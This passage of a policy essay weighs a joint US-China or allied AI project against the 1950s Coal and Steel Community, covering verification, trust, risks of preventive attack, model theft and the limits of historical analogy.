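Private ownership does not reassure rivals much either. Patell and Guest note that the American government awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. Chinese military researchers had already treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. American policy, in turn, assumes that China's leading AI developers have ties to its army, although The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against American chip controls,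 maintains that they are civilian firms with little or no such connection.

### Rivals or allies

The answers differ according to who the members are:

| | France and West Germany in the 1950s | United States and China | United States and its allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input | Coal and steel on members' own land | Chips that depend on suppliers in other countries | Chips, with most of the key suppliers able to join |
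| What members could see | Firms' records and mills, but not weapons | Numbers of chips and their power use | The same, with more trust and shared intelligence |
| Main gain for the stronger or rising member | Equal status and an end to controls | Less risk of attack or of a dangerous race | Money, suppliers and political support |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of market rights | High for China until it has enough chips, low for the United States | High for most allies, low for the United States |
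| Outside protector | United States | None | None, because the protector is a member |
| Control of firms | Binding rules, weakly enforced | Uneven | Uneven, and different in each country |

An allied group has more in common with the Six of 1950, because its members are mostly democracies and already cooperate on defence. A pool could also protect its members' access to chips. Negele and colleagues note that the Biden administration's rules on AI exports, since revoked, limited the number of chips that 18 European Union countries could buy. Most of these countries are in NATO. A guaranteed right to chips and models would remove a source of resentment, as the pool did for France.

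But this would do little to prevent a war, since nobody expects the Netherlands to attack the United States over chips. The Six also had a protector outside the Community, whereas in an allied AI project the United States would be both the strongest member and the protector. A quarrel over AI might therefore weaken the alliance that keeps the other members safe.

An allied pool could also make war with China more likely. The Cairo Review's essay, which opposes the controls, warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive system, it might attack their data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. The essay also said that American policy would continue to block progress on AI safety with China. The talks that began in 2026 count against that, although they have produced no binding rules. The warning about Taiwan is harder to dismiss, because some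 analysts expect the same fear of a decisive lead to prompt an attack on data centres.

Hatz's review describes a similar difficulty with the Baruch Plan of 1946. On Boudreaux and colleagues' reading, the Soviet Union rejected the American proposal because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. China would have reason to see an AI project with an American majority the same way. An allied pool might help if it used its lead to slow down and offered China equal terms, but the leading plan assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder.

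### The case for a pool between rivals

The best argument for a pool between the United States and China is that each could learn what the other was doing. A government might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed, and the Cairo Review's essay suggests that this belief could matter more than who was really ahead. Engineers from both countries working in the same data centres would know much more about each other's work than spies or satellites could reveal. Each government would also learn something about the other's intentions from its willingness to admit foreign engineers, as France did about West Germany's when Adenauer accepted the pool.

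A government would also have a reason not to attack a project it partly controlled, because it would lose its own staff, chips and access to the models. It might also already have everything the attack was meant to deny its rival. Pooling coal and steel gave France a weaker reason of this kind, because French and German mills remained separate.

Regular work together could also build trust. Yoram Haftel's findings on regular meetings of senior officials somewhat support this, though friendly governments may also meet more often. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz cites, studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that cooperation on more complex technology required more trust, because each side had to risk exposing sensitive information. Rivals might therefore do better to begin with simple exchanges, such as incident reports, than with a joint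 laboratory.

All of these arguments depend on the joint project being the only one that matters. If either country secretly had a better laboratory, the shared one would falsely reassure the other.

### The case against

A joint laboratory might produce a superintelligent system sooner, perhaps before developers know how to control it. The laboratory would combine the two strongest programmes, and Goldstein and Salib want it to have the best researchers and the world's largest stock of chips. They expect it to take more care, which is plausible, but both governments would still be funding it to stay ahead of everyone else.

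The laboratory would also spread dangerous capabilities. If the partnership collapsed, both countries would have the same advanced systems and the knowledge to improve them. The research that Hatz reviews is divided on how dangerous that would be. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found particular dangers when competitors were closely matched, whereas the preventive war argument holds that a large gap is more dangerous. The first concerns careless development and the second deliberate attack, so a pool that made an attack less likely might not reduce the risk from careless development.

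A single laboratory with the best models would be a tempting target for seizure or theft. Germany seized the French ore fields in 1914 even though German firms already owned some of them. In a crisis, the country hosting the laboratory could take over its buildings and chips. A foreign partner or an outsider might steal the models without sending soldiers. Hatz cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security.

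A joint authority could also threaten people in its member countries and in states outside it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Two superpowers that agreed with each other might also use such an authority to exclude all other countries.

These objections apply most strongly to a joint laboratory. Mutually inspected limits on training would not speed up development or give either country the other's models, but they would require both countries to give up possible benefits and inspectors to find violations with tools that are only partly ready.

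### What the comparison with 1950 can support

Writers on AI more often look to nuclear weapons than to coal and steel for lessons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and harder to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. An institution that worked for uranium may therefore fail for AI.

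Hatz agrees that the differences are large but thinks analogies can still be useful. They can give people concepts for describing a problem, show them what has failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar. Even a failed analogy can be useful if it shows why a policy that once succeeded would not work again. Her review selects works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so it is probably better evidence of how analogies can help than of how often they mislead.

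Some of the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology apply less to coal and steel, which were useful throughout the economy and produced by firms, many of them private. But people who cite the Coal and Steel Community usually choose it because France and Germany have stayed at peace, whereas nuclear history includes failures such as the Baruch Plan as well as treaties that worked. They could also have chosen the steel cartel of 1926, which did not prevent the Second World War. Since the peace had several possible causes, copying the Community's institutions might leave out the one that mattered. The comparison can also make a weak agreement sound stronger than it is, as it did for the 2018 European declaration on AI.

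The Community's records are more useful to negotiators as a guide to particular problems than as proof that pooling brings peace. For example, enforcement over the West German miners' bonus was slow, and enforcement that slow would be useless for AI, because a model can become outdated within months.
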